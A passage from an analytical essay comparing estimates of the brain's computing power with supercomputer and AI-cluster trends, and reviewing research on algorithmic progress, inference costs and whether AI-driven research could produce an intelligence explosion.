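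Estimates for brain emulation are much larger. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) called the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and repeated a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The requirements depend on how much biology the emulation includes. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes the roadmap's figures for three levels of detail: 10¹⁸ for a network of firing neurons, 10²² with the electrical behaviour of the cells, and 10²⁵ with their metabolism. The higher figures are a poor guide to what AI needs, because a superintelligence does not have to reproduce the internal workings of a brain to outperform people.

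### The three views of 1992

Vinge described a workshop held in August 1992 by Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority there thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that hardware parity with the brain was ten to forty years away. Another minority thought single neurons might compute far more than generally believed, in which case the hardware might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

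Vinge did not give the speed of the largest computer of 1992, but later machines allow a rough estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues list Japan's Earth Simulator at 4.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2004 and the American machine El Capitan at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ some twenty years later, which implies growth of about 1.7 times a year. Extrapolating back from 2004 at that rate gives about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for 1992, or roughly 10¹¹. An error of a few-fold matters little here, because the optimists' and pessimists' estimates were seven orders of magnitude apart.

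On this basis the optimists put the brain at no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the figure Moravec later reached, and the pessimists at up to 10²¹, which Carlsmith thought a machine was unlikely to need to exceed to match the brain. The largest AI clusters now approach even the higher figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 AI supercomputers. The fastest in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, with a peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The table divides that speed by several estimates of the brain's speed.

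| Estimate | FLOP/s for one brain | Brains that Colossus could match in raw speed |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1980s | 10¹³ | 20 million |
| Optimists of 1992 (upper limit); Moravec, 1990s | 10¹⁴ | 2 million |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10¹⁵ | 200,000 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10¹⁶ | 20,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of main range | 10¹⁷ | 2,000 |
| Pessimists of 1992 (upper limit) | 10²¹ | 0.2 |

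Even on the most pessimistic view, Colossus was only a factor of five short of the 10²¹ FLOP/s needed. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading clusters grew by a factor of 2.5 a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the largest cluster would pass 10²¹ FLOP/s around the end of 2026.

In this comparison, supercomputers and AI clusters are measured with different kinds of arithmetic. Supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, while the figure for Colossus is for 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps about three and is much faster. El Capitan's 16-bit speed is about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 22% of Colossus's and roughly 25 times its own 64-bit speed. The 16-bit figure is an advertised maximum, so the real ratio between El Capitan's two speeds is probably smaller. At 64 bits, El Capitan is still about 17,000 times faster than the optimists'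 estimate for the brain, but nearly 600 times slower than the pessimists'.

The 16-bit figure is better for AI. Developers have moved their training from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit arithmetic, which they would not have done if the lower precision ruined the models, and nobody thinks a synapse is accurate to 16 decimal digits, as 64-bit arithmetic roughly is. The 64-bit figure is better for judging how far hardware has advanced by the standards of 1992.

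The majority's forecast was also fairly accurate. Several supercomputers exceeded Moravec's estimate of 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, about ten years after the workshop. In the 1980s he had predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach this speed by 2020 or 2030. According to Carlsmith, a chip at about that price could run ten times as fast by 2020. Moravec later predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second by about 2030. In 2025, the hardware of Colossus cost about $3,500 for each 10¹⁴ operations per second, so this forecast is roughly on course, at least for 16-bit arithmetic.

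### Parity without superintelligence

If Carlsmith's best guess is right, the fastest computers reached parity with the human brain around 2010, when the trend in supercomputers crossed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. No superhuman intelligence appeared for at least fifteen years afterward. This delay is consistent with Vinge's expectation that software would lag behind hardware, but he did not say how long the lag would last, and it cannot be determined from hardware trends. Those trends alone can be used to estimate the earliest plausible date for superhuman intelligence, but they are little help in predicting when it will actually arrive.

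Hardware explains part of the delay. Parity concerns the speed needed to run a finished system, but a developer also has to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that played about five million games during training. A person can become a strong player after a tiny fraction of that number. So a computer fast enough to run a human-level mind may be far too slow to train one.

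That explanation now accounts for less than it used to. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations in its first twenty years. Colossus could perform as many in a little over two hours, even at 40% of its peak speed, the rate that Pilz and colleagues assume for real training runs. Laboratories train their largest models for months. If Carlsmith's figure is anywhere near right, they already use far more computation on one model than a person uses to grow up, and they lack a method that learns as much from it. Evolution also shaped the brain before birth, so the comparison somewhat favors the brain.

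Hardware does matter to progress in AI. In the 1970s, AI researchers' computers performed about a million operations per second, which Moravec estimated was six to eight orders of magnitude too slow. He recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought at the time that existing computers were sufficient and that the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs.

Vinge wrote that if the pessimists were right about the brain, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design. Progress didn't level off, and El Capitan is some 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator was in 2004. This shows that hardware could keep improving for decades without a superhuman designer, which Vinge had doubted, but it doesn't prove the pessimists wrong about the brain.

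Parity also doesn't show which route will lead to superhuman intelligence. Hardware with the computing power of 200,000 brains could run one enormous mind or 200,000 ordinary ones. The 200,000 minds would exceed the tens of thousands of experts in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence if anyone had software that could do an expert's work as fast as a brain, using the same computing power.

### Where the growth comes from

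Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, so more chips and better chips contributed about equally to faster clusters. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, so speed per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. Their data covers perhaps 10–20% of AI supercomputer capacity, and their cost estimates can be off by a factor of three, but the trend is steep enough to hold despite errors of that size. For computing in general, Genewein and colleagues report that computation per dollar has improved by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the long run, and that hardware investment has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the past decade.

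Rising spending therefore explains about 70% of the growth in cluster speed, measured on a logarithmic scale. This growth depends mostly on how much companies are willing to spend, whereas the curve Vinge extrapolated depended mostly on engineering. At 2.5 times a year, cluster speed increases tenfold in two and a half years. If budgets stopped growing and the only gains came from cheaper computing, the same increase would take about eight years.

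Budgets cannot grow at this rate for long. Colossus cost about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trends continue, the leading machine of 2030 will run at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s and cost $200 billion. They think this is achievable, citing the $500 billion that the Stargate project announced for AI infrastructure. They also describe a cycle in which investment produces better AI, which attracts users, who attract more investment.

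An OpenAI chart showed the company's computing capacity and revenue both tripling every year. When readers asked the philosopher Toby Ord about it in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), which Toby Tremlett opened on the EA Forum, he accepted the numbers but doubted that more computing had caused the revenue. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much computing OpenAI could afford. More generally, he argued that steady gains from exponentially growing inputs must eventually end. He expected the boost to AI progress from adding chips to fall by about half, with appreciable slowing from 2027, though he allowed that a new way of using computation might take over.

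### Power and chips

Pilz and colleagues consider electricity the most serious limit. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households use. The power demand of leading clusters doubled every year because their speed grew much faster than their energy efficiency, which improved by only 34 percent a year. At that rate, the largest cluster in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses.

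Today's computers use far more energy than the minimum set by physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. Carlsmith calculated that a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased one bit, and about 10¹⁹ with today's multiplier designs, which erase many more bits per operation. The second figure is equivalent to 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation. Colossus uses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules, some 750,000 times as much. At the current rate of improvement, hardware would take more than forty years to close that gap.

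The brain's efficiency is a nearer target. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does about 75 times as much computation per joule as Colossus, and hardware improving at the current rate would take about fifteen years to match it. The same computation now draws about 1.5 kilowatts on a machine like Colossus, slightly more than an average American household uses.

Chip supply looks less restrictive. The leading machine of 2030 would need about two million chips, and Pilz and colleagues thought production could probably keep up. In March 2025, the American, Chinese and European systems in their data together had the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100 chips. Including systems missing from the data, the total was probably equivalent to 5 to 10 million H100s. Two million chips would have been 20–40% of that, so one laboratory could buy such a machine only if the whole industry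 kept growing.

Power and chips limit both routes. A training run needs them at one site or a few well-connected sites, while a network of running copies needs only enough in total, since its owner can put each copy wherever there is spare electricity. Training and running copies also compete for the same chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest companies' clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the biggest training runs at the time required, so a company with one of these clusters has had ample spare capacity for experiments and for serving users.

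### Moving data

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached it, and data transfer has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, the peak speed of hardware has roughly tripled, while the rate at which chips read from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the capacity of the links between chips by a factor of 1.4. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than speed. El Capitan has 540 times as much memory as the Earth Simulator and is 42,400 times as fast.

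The memory wall limits the output of a single agent much more than the combined output of many agents sharing a chip. To write one token (a word or part of a word), a language model reads its parameters from memory and performs about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. If each parameter takes up two bytes, the chip does about one operation per byte. Suppose the chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but read only 3 × 10¹² bytes per second. Serving one agent then uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity, and it spends the rest of the time waiting for data. It could use the spare capacity to serve about 300 agents at once, because they can all share each read of the parameters. In practice the gain is smaller, since every agent also needs memory for its own text.

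Modern hardware is therefore much better at running many copies at a moderate speed than one copy very fast. In Bostrom's terms, it favours collective superintelligence over speed superintelligence, and it will do so more strongly if arithmetic keeps improving faster than memory. Slow memory slows training less, because training works through many texts at once. Training is limited more by the links between chips, which have to carry corrections to the parameters after every step.

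Signal delay is the one limit here that more spending cannot remove. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, so they need a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. This delay hardly affects agents that take several seconds to write a message, but it matters a great deal for a system whose parts have to stay synchronized. Typical brain emulations update every neuron and synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A signal covers only 20 kilometres in that time, so an emulation that runs in real time and exchanges data at every update has to fit within one city.

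Communication delays seem longer to a mind that runs faster. To Bostrom's emulation, running at a million times human speed, a tenth of a second would feel like 28 hours, and an answer from a colleague on another continent would seem to take more than two days, even if the colleague replied at once. Very fast minds in a network would therefore have to be close together or divide their work into pieces that need little discussion.

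### Training across distant sites

If no single site can supply 9 gigawatts, a laboratory could spread one training run over nine sites with 1 gigawatt each. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to do more of this as power becomes scarce. Their records count only clusters on a single campus, and a training run spread over several campuses could use more power than any one of them can supply.

The obstacle is the amount of data the sites have to exchange. If a model has a trillion parameters and each site sends a two-byte correction for every parameter, each site has to send two trillion bytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange corrections after every step, they are idle 94% of the time.

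The remedy is to synchronise less often:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each then works out how far its parameters have moved and sends that difference to the other sites.
4. All of them apply the average of the differences and start again from the same new parameters.

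If each step takes 10 seconds, the sites now compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and wait for 160, so they lose only about 3% of their time. They can shorten the wait by rounding the differences to fewer digits before sending them.

The copies diverge between exchanges because each site's changes suit its own recent data. The average of the copies may not suit any site's data particularly well, so the model can learn less from the same amount of computation. This loss grows with more sites and longer intervals between exchanges. The laboratory has to weigh it against the benefit of using power stations that are hundreds of kilometres apart.

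A model trained across many sites is still one model, so it counts as a single machine. A shortage of power at individual sites would therefore favour networks only if training across distant sites wasted so much computation that laboratories preferred to train several smaller models and have them work together.

### What it costs to run many agents

On hardware costs alone, a large network looks affordable. Colossus cost an average of $35,000 per chip, and each chip performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess for one brain. If a chip lasts four years and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the chip and its electricity cost about $1.15 an hour, excluding buildings and staff, which is less than most experts are paid. Hardware for 50,000 such minds would cost $1.75 billion, a quarter of what Colossus did.

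Real agents can cost much more, because current models often solve hard problems by writing very long chains of reasoning. Ord argues that agents can do longer and longer tasks, but that the dollar cost of those tasks may be growing even faster than their length. Training that rewards successful solutions helps largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs, which add to the cost of every run. He admits that the cost data is limited and gives only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

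*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from the research organisation Epoch AI, accepts much of this but argues that the burden does not last. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, a model called o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold in a year.

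Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. These figures may overstate the fall, because developers achieve some of the savings by training small models to imitate large ones, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work. Models below a certain size probably also cannot be good general agents at all.

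Genewein and colleagues assume a more cautious fourfold improvement each year, which combines cheaper hardware with more efficient software. Even at that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that total spending may not fall, because more advanced AI may need much more computation and rivals in fields such as cyber-defence may respond to lower prices by using more of it.

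Demand may limit the number of digital minds more than the supply of computing power does. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projected hundreds of millions of them by the early 2030s and thought computing power was unlikely to be the hard limit. He counted systems with traits such as stable goals and a personality, many of them virtual friends and secretaries, so his figure is not an estimate of how many expert-level researchers the same chips could run.

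Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, since Ord mainly describes the newest abilities, while Epoch AI describes how their price changes afterwards. When a new ability appears, its owner may be able to afford only a few copies at full strength. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, after two to three years a hundred copies will cost as much as one did at first, but by then a better single model will probably be available. A large network will therefore usually consist of agents a generation or two behind the best machine, unless its owner is willing to pay a great deal for the newest ones.

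## Measurements of software progress

Agents become cheaper to run as chips and software improve. Better software also improves the results of each training run. Researchers measure software progress as gains in algorithmic efficiency, which rises when the same performance requires less computation. If one training method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and a later one needs 10²³, algorithmic efficiency has improved tenfold.

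Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency gain from algorithmic progress. If a later method needs a tenth as much computation as an earlier one, a laboratory that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the later method should do as well as one that uses 10²⁵ with the earlier method, provided that the saving also holds for larger models. Most published estimates assume that it does. The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because better training data also saves computation, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out.

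### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Most later work starts from a gain of about three times a year, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They used each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. They began with a known formula:

loss = E + a/N^x + b/D^y

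N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better software has the same effect as extra parameters and text, and that both effects grow by a fixed percentage each year. They looked for the growth rates that best reproduced the 231 results. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so adding the two rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

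By this method, the computation needed to reach a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The 95% confidence interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 6 to 2 times a year. At 8.4 months per halving, the gain over nine years would be about 7,500 times. Ho and colleagues' own rough extrapolation for 2014 to 2023 was higher, at about 22,000 times, though they never observed a saving that large in their data. Physical computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, and they credited it with most of the improvement in language models.

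A second team used benchmark scores instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores about 50% when the two are equal. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. They then assumed that

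capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same software. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted the same improvement from computation alone would have had to use e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much each year.

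The estimate of 6 times a year depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. If extra computation helps only a little, more of the improvement must come from software. Estimating k from the LLaMA 2 family gives a gain of 4 times a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 (no progress) and 50.

The highest of the three figures comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that score with less training computation than any before them. The median line fell 16-fold a year,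 and a weighted average fell almost 60-fold. But the individual lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two models. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2-fold and 200-fold.

### Why the estimates disagree

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that the result is possible and can often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training computation. But distillation requires the larger model to exist first. If followers catch up quickly, rivals can soon copy a superhuman system, but the rate of catch-up is little help in predicting when anyone will build one.

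The estimates also cover different stages of training. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covers only the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Later training in step-by-step reasoning brought a further gain of roughly tenfold on some benchmarks, and MIRI's figures include part of that gain.

The estimated contribution of software also depends on the choice of performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old models can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra computation, which makes software seem to have contributed little. If the target is so hard that old models may not reach it with any realistic amount of computation, software seems to have contributed almost everything.

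Software progress is also hard to separate from hardware progress when both happen together. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this error, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study estimated.

One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed the high figures on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. The author removed both models and got 44-fold and 16-fold, close to the original results. The commenter withdrew the claim but still considered the figures too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Even so, the commenter expected the computation needed to reach one particular score to fall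 about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, which the author thought quite likely.

A writer at Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks software improves severalfold each year, because different methods all give fast rates. His best guess is tenfold a year across all stages of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a lower guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

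| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2 to 6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with existing models | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |

### Savings that grow with the size of the model

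If software really had become 22,000 times as efficient, putting the old methods back into a modern model should erase most of that gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed innovations singly and in combination, and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same loss.

Most innovations saved less than a factor of two. All of them together saved a factor of 7.9, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so some of the innovations evidently do the same job. When Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, the total came to about 76.

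Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. In experiments with LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²² FLOP, the computation used for a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold advantage. At that size, a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the other innovations together contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold.

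The first two changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both become more valuable as models grow. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of new ideas may therefore have come from using a few ideas on ever larger machines.

This also means that the rate of progress depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the model for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow compared with ordinary transformers, because they are twice as efficient as those at every size.

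The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The 2023 figures for the LSTM extrapolate the trend across about five orders of magnitude of computation, so a small error in the slope would change them greatly. Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on training data. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, since models have kept improving when training computation grew little. Still, these experiments are the most direct evidence on where the gains came from, and they give good reason to doubt that software progress would continue at the same rate without more hardware.

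### A thousandfold gain in effective compute

To estimate the growth of effective compute, Genewein and colleagues multiply their two hardware trends, 1.5-fold a year for computation per dollar and 2.5-fold for spending, by a threefold gain in software efficiency:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold because every factor is uncertain. At 11.25-fold a year, a thousandfold gain takes ln(1,000)/ln(11.25) ≈ 2.9 years. The table shows how the answer changes if some of the trends stop or if software improves at the faster rate estimated in 2025.

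| What keeps improving | Years to a thousandfold gain, software at 3 times a year | Software at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and software | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Chips and software, with constant spending | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Software alone | 6.3 | 3.9 |

These figures assume that the largest training runs grow as fast as total hardware. The speed of the leading clusters has grown only 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, combined with threefold annual software progress, a thousandfold gain would take 3.4 years.

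In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, a thousandfold gain adds only 0.168 × ln(1,000) ≈ 1.2 units of capability, slightly more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5. Effective compute cannot show how many more steps of that size would lead to superhuman intelligence.

The 6.3 years for software alone is probably optimistic. If past gains came largely from methods that work better on bigger machines, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could not expect the same gains. The small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues, even with the published estimates included, amount to less than a hundredfold gain in eleven years, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take more than sixteen years.

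*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging evidence. It reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed and fairly modest goal. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take 7.4 years.

A breakthrough is also possible with a fixed stock of hardware. A laboratory that had owned 2023's computers in 2017 would have gained the transformer's full advantage as soon as it adopted the design. But researchers first have to recognise such a design, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that an idea that helps greatly at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test.

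### Hardware waiting for software

Efficiency trends help explain why software has lagged behind hardware, as Vinge expected. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of running models improves about 3-fold a year, similar to the rate for training them. If that rate had held for ten years, a program that now needs as much computing power as one brain would have needed about 59,000 times as much (3¹⁰) at the start. The first superhuman system will probably be similarly inefficient, so it is likely to need hardware much more powerful than a brain.

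Nobody can use these trends to work out when superhuman intelligence will arrive. Measures of algorithmic efficiency compare the amounts of computation needed to reach a level of performance that some model has already reached, so they don't measure how far models are from abilities that none of them has.

If the hardware already exists when the software is ready, progress could be very fast. Suppose a laboratory uses a cluster as fast as Colossus to train the first model that can do an expert's work. If the model uses a trillion parameters for each token, writing one token takes about 2 × 10¹² operations, and an agent that writes ten tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. At 40% of its peak speed, the cluster could run four million of these agents as soon as training ended. Memory limits could greatly reduce that number, but even 1% of it would be 40,000 agents, comparable to the group of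 experts in DeepMind's definition of superintelligence.

A successful machine could therefore become a large network within days. If the software had come before the chips, its owner would have had to wait years for factories to produce them.

Vinge expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution and possibly a surprise even to the researchers. He imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". Such a sudden change is most plausible if useful software appears all at once while the hardware to run it is idle. In practice, companies have found profitable uses for much weaker models, and their chips are already busy. They use some of that hardware to run each improvement in software, which leaves less room for one enormous jump.

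The stockpile of chips could still matter, because a company can quickly move chips between jobs. If AI systems that do research suddenly became more valuable than chatbots, the company could run far more of those systems without buying hardware.

### When AI improves its own software

Good's intelligence explosion requires more than a machine that can do AI research. Each improvement also has to make the next one come sooner, although the easiest discoveries will already be gone. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which in terms of growth rates is

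(dA/dt)/A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software and R is research effort. The left side is the percentage growth rate of software. The exponent λ describes the benefit of adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as software improves.

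When AI does the research instead of people, better software (a higher A) directly increases research effort (R), because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. In the simplest case, R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and software takes a year to double. After that, the growth rate is 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 times as high, so the next doubling takes about ten and a half months. Each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 years in total. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.6, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If λ and β are equal, growth is exponential.

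No real system improves infinitely. Genewein and colleagues expect physical and other limits to bend the curve into an S shape, though nobody knows how high it would rise before leveling off. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human research or hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

To estimate λ/β, researchers compare the growth of software with the growth of research effort. If software doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles, the ratio is 1. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates fall on both sides of 1. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out that these estimates assume software improves 3-fold a year, which they considered too low. Epoch AI's writer thinks that assuming 10-fold instead would raise the ratio several-fold. In this simple model the ratio would only roughly double, because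 it depends on the logarithm of the annual gain, and ln(10)/ln(3) is about 2.1. Doubling an estimate of 1 would still imply strong acceleration.

However, the same calculation counts any gains from larger training runs as researchers' work. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the true ratio could be much lower. After weighing both corrections, Epoch AI's writer considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before, but not impossible.

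### Experiments, people and harder ideas

AI systems that do research need chips both to think and to run experiments. Suppose every promising idea requires a test that uses 1% of a laboratory's experimental chips for a week. The laboratory can then run 100 tests a week, whether it has a thousand researchers or a million. Better researchers can choose their tests more wisely and design smaller ones, but where full-sized tests are necessary, extra thinking cannot replace chips.

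In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is high, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers. When it is close to zero, the scarcer of the two determines how much research gets done.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses two models of leading AI research to estimate σ, which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computation. In the baseline model, researchers and computation are strong substitutes, so extra AI researchers could keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The alternative model allows for experiments that have to grow along with the leading AI systems, and its estimate of σ is about zero. Both estimates rely on limited data on research computation and wages. The main question is therefore how large the necessary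 experiments are. Epoch AI cites a remark by Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, which gives some support to the alternative model.

People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. These are complements, so more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of the other. Better software can help by producing more AI research from each chip or by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do.

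This distinction matters for whether a superhuman machine or network comes first. If AI systems lack some necessary skill, such as judging which problems are worth working on, extra copies will soon be waiting for the few people who have it. A more capable AI could remove that bottleneck. If AI can already do every task, extra copies are more useful. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments, so it cannot show that either kind of improvement would be enough alone.

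Even if chips are plentiful and research no longer needs people, new ideas may become too hard to find. Genewein and colleagues call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, who has objected to theories of an intelligence explosion. Diminishing returns are common in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep improving at a steady rate.

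Computer science offers a closer comparison. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) traces many families of algorithms over several decades. In the 1970s, researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, but both rates later fell. Possible reasons are that researchers had already found the easy improvements and that some algorithms had reached their theoretical optimum. The second reason is less worrying for AI, since nobody has shown that current training methods are near theirs. The feedback model already includes diminishing returns, as β. They rule out acceleration only if they outweigh the extra research effort that better software provides.

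Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop. They draw on a general theory that Davidson and co-authors published in 2026, in which several technologies improve one another and economic growth pays for further research. They calculate the strength of a loop by multiplying the effects along it. If 1% better software raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up the discovery of better software by 0.8%, the strength of this loop is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Software also affects its own progress directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. If all these effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

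They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same benchmark method as Ho and colleagues on a different numerical scale. They estimate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%. At that rate, a ten-point gain would raise productivity about 2.4-fold, compared with the roughly 4-fold rise needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

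This suggests that AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough to keep the pace rising without more people or hardware. The 9% figure comes from a rough calculation based on reported gains among AI engineers, and there are signs that the figure is increasing. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the co-authors called the estimate "very loose". They did not think the evidence for any bottleneck was strong enough to rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

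### AI's share of AI research

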